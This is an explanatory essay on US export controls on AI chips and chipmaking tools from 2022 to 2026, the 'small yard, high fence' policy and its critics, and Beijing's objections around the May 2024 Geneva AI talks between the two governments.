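# US chip export controls, "small yard, high fence" and the Geneva AI talks of May 2024

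## What the United States restricted, before and after the Geneva talks

On 14 May 2024, US and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). They met in private, and each government published its own short summary afterwards.

By the Geneva talks in May 2024, the United States had spent nineteen months restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It had also announced limits on American investment in Chinese technology firms. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Advisor, called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning that restrictions should be few but strictly enforced. Some of the best-known measures came after the talks.

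### Chips, licences and goods made abroad

Training a large AI model mostly involves multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, an enormous number of times. Graphics processors and similar chips perform many thousands of these operations at once. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. A chip that computes quickly still spends part of its time waiting if it sends data slowly or if its memory cannot supply numbers fast enough. Arithmetic speed, link speed and memory speed therefore all affect how useful a chip is for AI, and US rules have limited each at different times.

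Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them with machines from a few American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. A government with authority over some of these firms can affect the whole supply chain.

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It keeps a list of controlled items with technical limits for each, and an exporter must apply for a licence if its product meets those limits and is going to a restricted destination. For most of the items discussed here, BIS reviews applications to export to China under a "presumption of denial", so applicants should expect a refusal. Other controls depend on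 how a product will be used or who the customer is. The Entity List names firms and institutions that US goods can't be sent to without a licence. A committee of several government departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or tools. It covers AI chips that a control on shipments from American ports would miss, since most leave factories in Taiwan. A foreign company needs an American licence to sell an advanced chip, even one that never enters the United States, if the sale meets three conditions. The chip must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or come from a plant whose main equipment is itself such a product. It must meet the technical thresholds on the control list. And the seller must know that the chip is going to China,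 or into a product bound for China.

### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad set of controls on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule's stated purpose was to limit China's use of advanced computing for military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance. It placed limits on chips, supercomputers, chipmaking and the work of Americans.

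Under the chip limit, a chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and excluding connections to ordinary working memory. Its computing power also had to score at least 4,800. BIS calculated this score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the length of each operation in bits, which puts chips that work with short numbers and chips that work with long ones on a single scale. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

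BIS defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations per second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 petaflops at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. Anyone who knew that a product was going into such a machine in China needed a licence. This rule covered a much wider range of chips than the 4,800 limit did, because it applied to chips that performed as few as 8 trillion operations per second. It could therefore block a large shipment of chips that an exporter was free to sell one by one.

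The limits on chipmaking aimed at China's ability to replace what it could no longer buy. A new entry on the control list covered certain machines for depositing thin films on silicon, described in fine detail: one item is a machine that can fill openings narrower than 40 nanometres with tungsten or cobalt, without gaps, below 500 °C. A broader end-use rule went with it. Any product under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, required a licence if the seller knew it would help to develop or make chips at a Chinese factory that produced any of the following:

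- logic chips at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or below, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced chips use;
- flash memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more;
- working memory (DRAM) with a half-pitch, a measure of how closely its features sit, of 18 nanometres or less.

For many products, the seller needed a licence even if it did not know what the factory made. Foreign-owned factories in China got a milder, case-by-case review if their parent company came from the United States or one of a group of friendly countries. The rule also required licences for products that would help Chinese firms build their own chipmaking equipment.

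The restrictions on "US persons" covered products that the United States could not otherwise control. US persons are American companies, citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and anyone inside the United States. They now needed a licence to ship, arrange the shipment of, or service equipment for an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the equipment was wholly foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based this requirement on an existing power over American support for weapons of mass destruction, which normally applied only where the US person knew of the forbidden use. BIS argued that suppliers often cannot tell how their products will be used in China, because the state deliberately joins civilian and military industry. It therefore announced that the listed activities could amount to such support and required a licence for them in every case.

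The tool limits took effect the same day, the limits on US persons on 12 October, and those on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. When companies later complained about the speed, BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile tools and components. BIS expected the whole rule to lead to about 1,700 additional licence applications a year, 1,600 of them from the new chip entries.

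### Why BIS changed the chip limit in 2023

The Nvidia A100, released in 2020 and for a time the standard chip for training AI, met both conditions of the 2022 rule. Nvidia's datasheet lists 624 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 312 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure, multiplied by its bit length, gives 4,992. The sheet also lists doubled figures for a shortcut that skips zeros, but the rule disregards them. The chip's links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

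In August 2022, when BIS was already restricting individual firms, Nvidia saw $400 million in quarterly sales at stake, according to Fortune (2023). Within weeks of the October rule, it had a substitute, the A800, on the Chinese market. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, while its other main specifications stayed the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. The 2022 rule applied only to chips that met both of its conditions, so the slower links were enough to free the A800 from the general licence requirement. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the American limit (Euronews, 2022), which mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could program to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

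A seller would still have needed a licence for the A800 if they knew it was for a supercomputer, defined as a system of at least 100 petaflops. The chip had the A100's peak of 19.5 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, so about 5,130 of them would reach that threshold. Unlike a limit on the chip itself, this condition depended on the seller knowing the buyer's plans.

Within a year, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that it had set the chip limit in the wrong place. BIS wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October 2023, that it had learned of more chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It dropped link speed from the limit. Under the 2022 rule, a designer could keep a chip under the limit by lowering that one number, with only a modest loss to the buyer.

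BIS kept the limit on computing power at 4,800 but now called the measure total processing performance. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation and summed over all the processing units on the chip. BIS tightened the definition because companies had complained that "operation" had no agreed meaning. The new definition counts multiply-and-add steps, each as two operations, and uses the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication.

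Had BIS stopped there, Chinese buyers could have turned to a larger number of smaller chips. It therefore added performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's die area in square millimetres. The die is the piece of silicon itself, and only logic dies with non-planar transistors count. A small chip made with an advanced process can have modest total performance but a high density. The limits for data-centre chips now formed two tiers:

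| Total processing performance | Performance density | Consequence for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more, below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | advance notice to BIS |

A seller who gives notice waits up to 25 days while the government decides whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. Chips for consumer products such as gaming computers are exempt below 4,800 and need only a notice above that.

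Under the density limit, a data-centre chip with a performance of 1,600 stays outside both tiers only if its die is larger than 500 square millimetres. Three such chips together reach the old limit of 4,800, but they use more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, while the A100 exceeds 4,800 with a single die of 826 square millimetres. A buyer can still assemble the same computing power, but needs nearly twice as much silicon and has to connect more chips. Below 1,600 there is no density limit at all, so BIS made the workaround expensive but did not close it.

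The A800 failed the new test. Its performance of 4,992 exceeds the 4,800 limit regardless of the speed of its links, and its density, based on the A100's die, is about 6.0, also above the 5.92 limit. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, fell below the thresholds. Its reported specifications are 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 148 trillion at 16 bits, which gives a total processing performance of 2,368. That is 32 points, or 1.3 per cent, below the threshold for notice. Its die measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for chips of its performance.

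| Chip | Total processing performance | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | free: links too slow | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | free: computing power too low | free: just under both tiers |

Because the rule no longer covered link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 faster links than the A100 has. It also gave the H20 about twice the A100's memory speed, which neither rule measured and which matters a lot for running a finished model. The H20 was therefore much weaker for training but rather good for running finished models. On the day of the Geneva talks, it was legal to sell in China without a licence, though the US government changed its status more than once in 2025.

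The 2023 rule also dealt with evasion, after BIS read reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. The rule required a licence for sales of the most powerful chips anywhere in the world if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries through which chips might travel, with a presumption of approval for most of them. BIS only asked for comments on companies that rent out computing power over the internet. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added more types of chipmaking equipment and clarified what US persons could still do.

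### American investment in Chinese technology

Export controls restrict goods, software and services, but an American fund could still finance a Chinese chip company. A public commenter on the 2022 rule raised this, citing venture capital and private equity firms that helped China acquire talent and equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that Executive Order 14105 would address it.

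President Biden's executive order of 9 August 2023 covers investment in three Chinese industries: semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. It instructed the Treasury Department to write a rule that would ban the most sensitive investments and require investors to report others. The Treasury published an outline for comment the same day and issued the final rule on 28 October 2024. The restrictions began only when the rule took effect on 2 January 2025.

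The rule bans investment in Chinese companies that design or make advanced chips, which it defines using several of BIS's limits. The ban also covers chip-design software, certain chipmaking machines, advanced packaging and supercomputers. Investors need only report stakes in companies that work on less advanced chips. The rule also bans investment in quantum computers and certain quantum sensors and networks, with no report-only category for these technologies.

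The rule bans investment in a company developing an AI system exclusively for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or one that the company intends for such use. It also bans investment where training takes more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Investors must report deals involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations, and some systems that need less computing but have sensitive uses, such as cybersecurity or the control of robots. Reports are due within 30 days of completion. The rule covers purchases of shares, joint ventures, new factories and some loans, but exempts ordinary trading in listed securities.

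None of these duties applied to investors in May 2024. The United States had only a signed order and a published outline at that point, so the Chinese delegation in Geneva could see the direction of American policy but not its exact terms.

### The rule of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended its controls to the third property of an AI chip, its memory. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory dies placed right beside the processor, so that data travel a very short distance over a very wide connection. Nearly every leading AI chip depends on it, and three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States, made almost all of it. The limit applies to stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area, which included all the high-bandwidth memory then in production.

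The control covered memory sold separately but not memory inside a finished processor, so the H20 remained on sale. It affected Chinese companies such as Huawei that design their own AI chips and need to buy memory for them.

The same package added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software to the control list. New foreign direct product rules extended American authority to more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for Japan, the Netherlands and some other allies. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers, chip factories and investment companies.

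The December 2024 rule came almost seven months after the Geneva meeting and cannot have shaped it. Accounts of American chip policy often group the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2024 together, and readers who assume all of them applied in May 2024 will overstate the restrictions in force when the two delegations met. Memory sales to China, for instance, were still largely unrestricted.

### What was in force on 14 May 2024

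- **From 18 February 2015:** Entity List restrictions on Chinese supercomputing institutions, beginning with the National University of Defense Technology and three national supercomputing centres, and later extending to many more Chinese companies.
- **From 7 October 2022:** licences for certain chipmaking machines and for supplies to advanced chip factories in China.
- **From 12 October 2022:** licences for US persons who support such factories.
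- **From 21 October 2022:** the supercomputer rule and the foreign direct product rules for advanced chips, for supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List.
- **From January 2023:** the same controls for Macau, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) of that month.
- **From 9 August 2023:** Executive Order 14105 on outbound investment, with no ban or reporting duty yet in effect.
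- **From 17 October 2023:** 13 further names on the Entity List, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023). They belonged to two Chinese chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries.
- **From 17 November 2023:** the limits on total processing performance and performance density, in place of the chip limit of 2022, and the wider controls on chipmaking equipment.
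- **From 4 April 2024:** corrections and clarifications to the 2023 rules, the last general revision of the chip controls before the delegations met.

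## Washington's case: few restrictions, strictly kept

### Where the phrase came from

"Small yard, high fence" grew out of an attempt to loosen American export controls. In 2010 the Obama administration wanted to reform a control system that had changed little since the end of the Cold War. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, made the military case for a shorter list of controlled goods in *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security* (2010). In the 1980s his job at the CIA had included tracking illegal transfers of American technology. He recalled that the list was so long that his staff wasted time on goods "you could buy at Radio Shack". He proposed "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items", with each item moving to a lower level of control as it became less sensitive.

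Several versions of the slogan circulated. Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives it as "higher fences around fewer items", and the consultancy Signal Group's *Export Control Reform* gives it as "higher walls around a smaller yard". On 8 May 2019 Samm Sacks, who studied Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, used today's wording in testimony to a House committee and credited it to Gates. She argued against blanket bans and a general break with Chinese technology. She thought a technology deserved stricter control if it was essential to military technology, few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understood it, and the United States was truly ahead. She warned against treating everything an army can use as "essential", because armies buy a lot of ordinary commercial equipment.

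Jake Sullivan adopted the phrase "small yard, high fence" on 12 October 2022, five days after the first chip rule. In his remarks on the National Security Strategy (2022), he said think tanks had cited the idea for years and added, "We are now implementing it." Sullivan's policy lengthened the control list, which Gates had used the idea to argue for shortening. The two uses still overlap, because Gates also wanted strict controls on "crown jewels" that no foreign company could duplicate, and advanced AI chips came close to that description in 2022.

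Sullivan had announced a larger change at a policy group's technology summit on 16 September (Remarks at the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2022). The United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in certain key technologies, a policy he called a "sliding scale". For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he now wanted "as large of a lead as possible". Under a sliding scale, companies can sell older chips abroad once better ones exist. If the aim is the largest possible lead, a chip's age is no reason to allow its export, and a fixed limit on computing power covers more of the market every year as chips improve.

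### The argument

Sullivan's case has to be pieced together from his speeches. It begins with the claim that a few technologies decide military power. He said that advanced chips and supercomputers help to develop and field weapons of mass destruction, hypersonic missiles, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. Better computing also speeds up research in almost every scientific field. A country that sells its rival the best chips therefore strengthens many weapons programmes at once, including some not yet conceived.

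Sullivan took questions at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, after his speech of 27 April 2023. He said that Chinese policy ties the country's major industrial firms to its security apparatus (transcript in Brookings Institution, *The Biden Administration's International Economic Agenda*, 2023). If so, an American exporter can't make a sale safe by choosing a civilian customer, and a buyer's promise about how it will use a chip is worth little, so the control has to apply to the chip itself.

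Sullivan also had to show that officials can confine such controls to the technologies that matter. His main evidence was the level of detail in the October 2022 rule, which specified restrictions "down to the tool". In his remarks at the Brookings Institution (2024), on 23 October of that year, he listed four questions that officials ask before they impose a control:

- Is the technology foundational to national security, or likely to become so?
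- Where does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are trying hard to close, and where is it behind and open to coercion?
- Could competitors quickly find a substitute, at home or in a third country?
- How broad a coalition could the United States build and sustain around the control?

Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, told the news service Medill on the Hill that these questions suggested a more moderate tone than Sullivan's remarks of two years earlier and a more realistic view of what controls can achieve. The questions are a sensible way to judge whether a control would work, but they don't establish how much military value a technology must have before it belongs in the yard, or when officials should remove it.

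In his *Remarks on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan rejected the Chinese charge of a "technology blockade", arguing that narrow controls allow ordinary trade to continue. Borrowing from Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, he said that the United States was for "de-risking" and against "decoupling", or separating the two economies. De-risking leaves most trade alone and deals with particular dangers. When the moderator asked about it, Sullivan described it as resilient supply chains and protection from coercion, which concerns what Americans buy from China. By October 2024 he also used the word for limits on what Americans sell. A country could do either without the other, and the chip controls limit sales.

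The last part of the case is that Washington should not trade a security measure for goodwill. Sullivan said in October 2022 that the United States would work with China on common problems "not as a favor, and not in exchange for our principles", but because cooperation was in its own interest. He was speaking of cooperation in general, mainly on climate change, but the reasoning extends easily to chips. If a control keeps dangerous weapons out of a rival's hands, lifting it makes the United States less safe, and neither country should need a concession to discuss a shared danger if both benefit from the discussion. American officials took this position in Geneva, where they treated the controls as non-negotiable.

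Two of these claims are hard to reconcile. The more closely Chinese companies and the Chinese military work together, the harder it is to find a technology that is safe to sell, and the less plausible it is that narrow controls will be enough. Sullivan acknowledged the difficulty when the moderator asked how narrow the coming limits on American investment would be. He replied that there was "no clear mathematical formula" and that the administration was taking its time because so much commercial activity in China bears on national security. He proposed starting with modest steps and taking further ones once officials had seen how the first worked. That is a reasonable way to make policy under uncertainty, but it left the boundary of the "small yard" unsettled in 2023.

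### How large is the yard?

William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), objected within days of the September 2022 speech. In CSIS's *Schrödinger's Cat Emerges from the Bag* (2022), he wrote that Sullivan had abandoned the long-standing policy of higher fences around fewer items. He worried most about American technology companies losing the export revenue they rely on. Sacks had explained in 2019 that leading chip companies make substantial profits in China and put much of that money into research. A control that shuts them out of the Chinese market could therefore reduce the American lead it was meant to protect.

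David Wessel, who moderated the Brookings event, told Sullivan that keeping the largest possible lead "didn't sound like a national security argument" and asked whether the aim was to stop China from competing. Sullivan answered that American companies still sold China many semiconductors, along with biotechnology and clean-energy products. He added that most of the September speech had been about investment at home, and that export controls remained subject to the principle of small yard, high fence. His answer shows that the administration accepted a limit, but he did not say where a policy of keeping the largest possible lead would stop.

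Sullivan's test for which technologies to control also became looser. In April 2023 he said that controls would stay focused on technology that "could tilt the military balance". In October 2024 he spoke of technologies that will define "national security and strategic competition", a category that could include much civilian industry.

In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, an essay for the Asia Society, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that a targeted effort gradually came to cover large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security argued in The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024) that the administration wanted to transform technological competition without upsetting the world economy, and was falling short on both goals because they conflict.

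Defenders of the policy can point to the reason for each update. The 2023 rule, for instance, restored a restriction that BIS had meant to impose but that Nvidia's A800 had escaped. The updates also narrowed some controls while widening others. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that the October 2023 package extended the controls on chipmaking equipment to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, but focused the limits on US persons more narrowly to avoid unintended effects. Sullivan argued that the need to persuade allies also limited expansion.

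The defence is convincing for the A800 but less convincing for other additions. When BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it added a new category of goods, even though the purpose was still to limit China's AI computing. Critics who count products, customers and countries conclude that the yard grew a lot between 2022 and 2024, while defenders who count purposes conclude that it hardly grew. The critics' measure is the better guide to the policy's effects, because Chinese buyers and American exporters have to deal with the restrictions on products.

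Trade figures give better support to the claim that ordinary commerce continued. In April 2023 Sullivan pointed out that trade between the two countries had set a record in 2022. That record alone is weak evidence, because the chip limits applied only in the last ten weeks of that year. Goods trade fell from about $690 billion in 2022 to about $575 billion in 2023, the first full year of controls, according to the US Census Bureau. Nearly all of that fall came from American imports of Chinese goods, which export controls do not restrict. American exports to China fell by only about $6 billion, to roughly $148 billion.

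The sales at stake were also small beside total trade. In August 2022 Nvidia saw $400 million a quarter at risk, or $1.6 billion a year, which is less than 0.25% of that year's US–China goods trade. Most of these chips ship from Taiwan, so many of the lost sales would not appear in US–China trade figures. Sullivan was right that the controls left most trade alone. But a chip's share of trade has little to do with its importance to an AI developer, so we can't tell from these figures whether the restrictions were mild.

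Some critics thought the administration had restricted too little. In *The Case for a Hard Break With China* (2023), Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, and Gabriela Rodriguez argued that de-risking was not enough. They rejected the idea that the United States can fence off a few technologies and safely continue the rest of the relationship. On this view, a small yard is a mistake no matter how well officials choose the technologies in it.

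### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued its broadest chip rule, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, sorted countries into tiers, and placed the first controls on the weights of certain AI models, the learned numbers that make a model work. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, as the same firm reported in *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The rule would have made nearly every country part of a policy that Sullivan had described as aimed at "a small number of countries", though a defender could say that it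 covered much the same chips as before and only closed routes through third countries.

In April 2025 the new administration told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2023 limits. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. Sullivan's argument doesn't justify this payment. Giving the government a share of the revenue doesn't reduce any risk the H20 poses to American security, and without such a risk there is no security reason to restrict the chip.

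The largest relaxation came on 15 January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones with case-by-case review. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times the H20's score. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the strict conditions exporters must meet. They have to certify that US supply is sufficient, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and take precautions over who the customers are and who can use the chips remotely.

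By 11 May 2026 the government had approved exports of 879,868 H200-class chips to China. Approved sales don't always take place, so this number is an upper limit on what Chinese companies had received under those licences. Approving that many is still hard to reconcile with the goal of the largest possible lead. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips by January 2026, and selling it to China while withholding its successors looks much like the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022.

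Meanwhile, BIS was tightening the rules for Chinese companies outside China. On 31 May 2026 it confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad was still in force, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The decision not to enforce the global rule had left the requirement's status unclear for about a year, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole letting Nvidia's top chips reach Chinese firms abroad*. The article calls the history of American chip policy one of "leakage and patching".

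Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres that others owned. In 2023 BIS had only asked for comments on this practice, but on 16 November 2026 it filed a rule that took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) describes how the rule works. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That equals about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading the chips over several buildings. Operators that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue.

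The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks buyers there may pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presented the measure as a way to stop circumvention, much as it had justified the 2023 update. The rule formally removed most of the global rule of January 2025.

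Two predictions about chip controls in Trump's second term were right about foreign data centres and wrong about the H200. Gertz expected the new administration to use Biden's controls at full force, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study that compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, reported early signs of further expansion.

Sullivan's phrase "small yard, high fence" now describes only part of the policy. The restricted goods are still a narrow slice of trade, and China still cannot freely buy the best chips. But since May 2024 the United States has extended licence requirements to more countries and to rented computing power, while loosening the restrictions on the chips themselves. Officials also have more discretion. Case-by-case review makes decisions harder to predict than a presumption of denial did, and the November rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wide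 discretion over which buyers will face more safeguards, as Wang reported in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (2026).

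## Beijing's case: the restrictions suppress China's development

Chinese officials have criticised each of the main American chip rules, usually within a day or two, and their statements repeat the same phrases year after year. Their underlying argument is that advanced chips are a tool of economic development, so a country that withholds them decides how far others may develop. China therefore treated chip controls as a proper subject for talks on AI.

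### How an American slogan became a Chinese complaint

On 8 October 2022, the day after BIS issued the first rule, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing trade measures to preserve its "technological hegemony" (Reuters, 2022). The Commerce Ministry, which runs China's export controls, complained on 10 October that Washington had ignored "the spirit of cooperation between the two sides", according to *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022). The two governments had recently cooperated to get nine Chinese organisations off the American "unverified list", which imposes extra procedures on exporters who deal with its members. Washington had then added 31 others.

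After the October 2023 rule, the Commerce Ministry attacked the American justification. It accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and demanded that Washington remove the controls altogether, according to Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023). In January 2024 Mao added that the controls violate the most-favoured-nation principle, according to Xinhua's *China slams US chip export control, supressing China's semiconductor industry* (2024). This principle of world trade law requires a country to offer every member the best terms it offers any of them. That law also makes an exception for security, so the charge holds only if the American security claim fails.

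Xi Jinping raised the complaint with President Biden at their summit near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' public summary of the closed meeting, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), Xi said that export controls, investment screening and sanctions seriously hurt China's legitimate interests. Biden had signed the outbound investment order three months earlier. Xi also said that stifling China's technological progress would deprive its people of their "right to development", which the UN General Assembly had declared a right in 1986. The two presidents agreed at the summit to hold government talks on AI, and China did not publicly make those talks conditional on the removal of any control.

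On 7 March 2024, about ten weeks before the Geneva meeting, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that attempts to create a "small yard, high fence" in AI would be mistakes "with historic consequences" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi on Global AI Governance*, 2024). Caixin's *Foreign Minister Says Beijing Ready to Work With Other Countries on AI* (2024) explained that he was referring to Washington's strategy.

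Sullivan had used the phrase to reassure people, since a small yard leaves most trade unrestricted. Wang used it to criticise any attempt by a leading country to keep a technology to itself, however small the yard. The usual Chinese translation, *xiaoyuan gaoqiang*, is a little harsher than the original because it has a high wall instead of a high fence. Wang used the phrase again in March 2025, after Sullivan had left office. He said that "high fences and small yards" could not stifle innovation and that nobody should use science to put up an "iron curtain", the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported.

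### Chips, development and trust

Chinese officials seldom set their reasoning out in order, but their statements contain the parts of an argument:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its uses are civilian.
2. A control on general-purpose AI chips therefore holds back the whole economy.
3. Washington calls this national security, but much of it is commercial rivalry.
4. A government that behaves this way cannot credibly ask for cooperation on AI safety.

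Hardly anyone disputes that AI is a general-purpose technology, and Sullivan's own argument for the controls relied on it.

The claim that the controls hold back China's economy is also stronger than American officials usually admit. Xi told Biden that innovation drives China's development. The American thresholds are based on a chip's performance regardless of how the buyer uses it, so a company training a translation model faces the same limit as one training a targeting system.

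"The whole economy" is still an exaggeration, because consumer chips, older chips and the H20 were on sale in May 2024. Xi and Wang also insisted that outside pressure cannot stop China's technological progress. If they are right, the controls do limited damage. Beijing can still say that the controls suppress China's development if it means that they cause delay, add cost and show hostile intent, but that is a smaller complaint than the loss of a right to development.

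The best evidence that Washington stretches "national security" comes from Americans, beginning with Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead. At a March 2024 press conference, Wang accused the United States of monopolising the high end of the value chain and keeping China at the low end (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2024). The Trump administration's 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for a share of the revenue supported this charge more strongly than any Chinese spokesman's statements had.

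But China's Commerce Ministry also said in October 2023 that the controls cause American chip companies heavy losses. A government that only wanted to protect its companies' profits would not stop them from selling to one of their largest markets. The evidence better fits a mixed motive, in which the Biden administration wanted a technological lead for the sake of national power and accepted commercial losses to keep it. As Beijing says, that goes beyond preventing particular weapons, but it isn't ordinary protectionism.

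The last step, about trust, rests on what Biden told Xi in November 2023. According to the Chinese readout, Biden said that the United States does not seek to contain or suppress China's development. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) instead opens with Biden emphasizing that the two countries are in competition. In March 2024, Wang judged Biden by the Chinese version. He said Washington had kept lengthening its sanctions list since the summit and asked what credibility a major country has if it "says one thing and does another".

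This matters for AI safety because cooperation may require each government to reveal information about its systems and their weaknesses. A government that believes its rival wants to keep it behind has reason to fear that the rival will use this information to design the next restriction. Governments can still cooperate despite such distrust, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed nuclear arms treaties while Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc.

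In practice, Beijing concluded that the controls belonged on the agenda, not that the talks should stop. Wang called AI cooperation between major countries vital in the same answer in which he attacked the "small yard, high fence" policy. In September 2026 the Foreign Ministry was still willing to continue the dialogue on a basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

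### Access to technology as a part of AI governance

China had already written its case against the restrictions into its general policy on AI. On 18 October 2023, a day after BIS released its second chip rule, China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi put forward. The state-run newspaper Global Times immediately contrasted Chinese openness with an American "blockade" in *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023). The timing made the contrast easy to draw, but the new rule did not prompt the initiative, which China can hardly have drafted in a day.

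The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains much that would look familiar to an American official. It calls for risk-based testing, systems that people can monitor and trace, lasting human control, and joint work against misuse by terrorists and criminals. It also urges prudence with military AI, especially by major countries. Other passages concern access to AI. They call for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, to share knowledge, and to make AI technologies available as open source. China also opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and barriers that disrupt the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". The initiative does not name the United States or chips, but this description closely fits American chip controls. The text also became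 an official document of the United Nations General Assembly.

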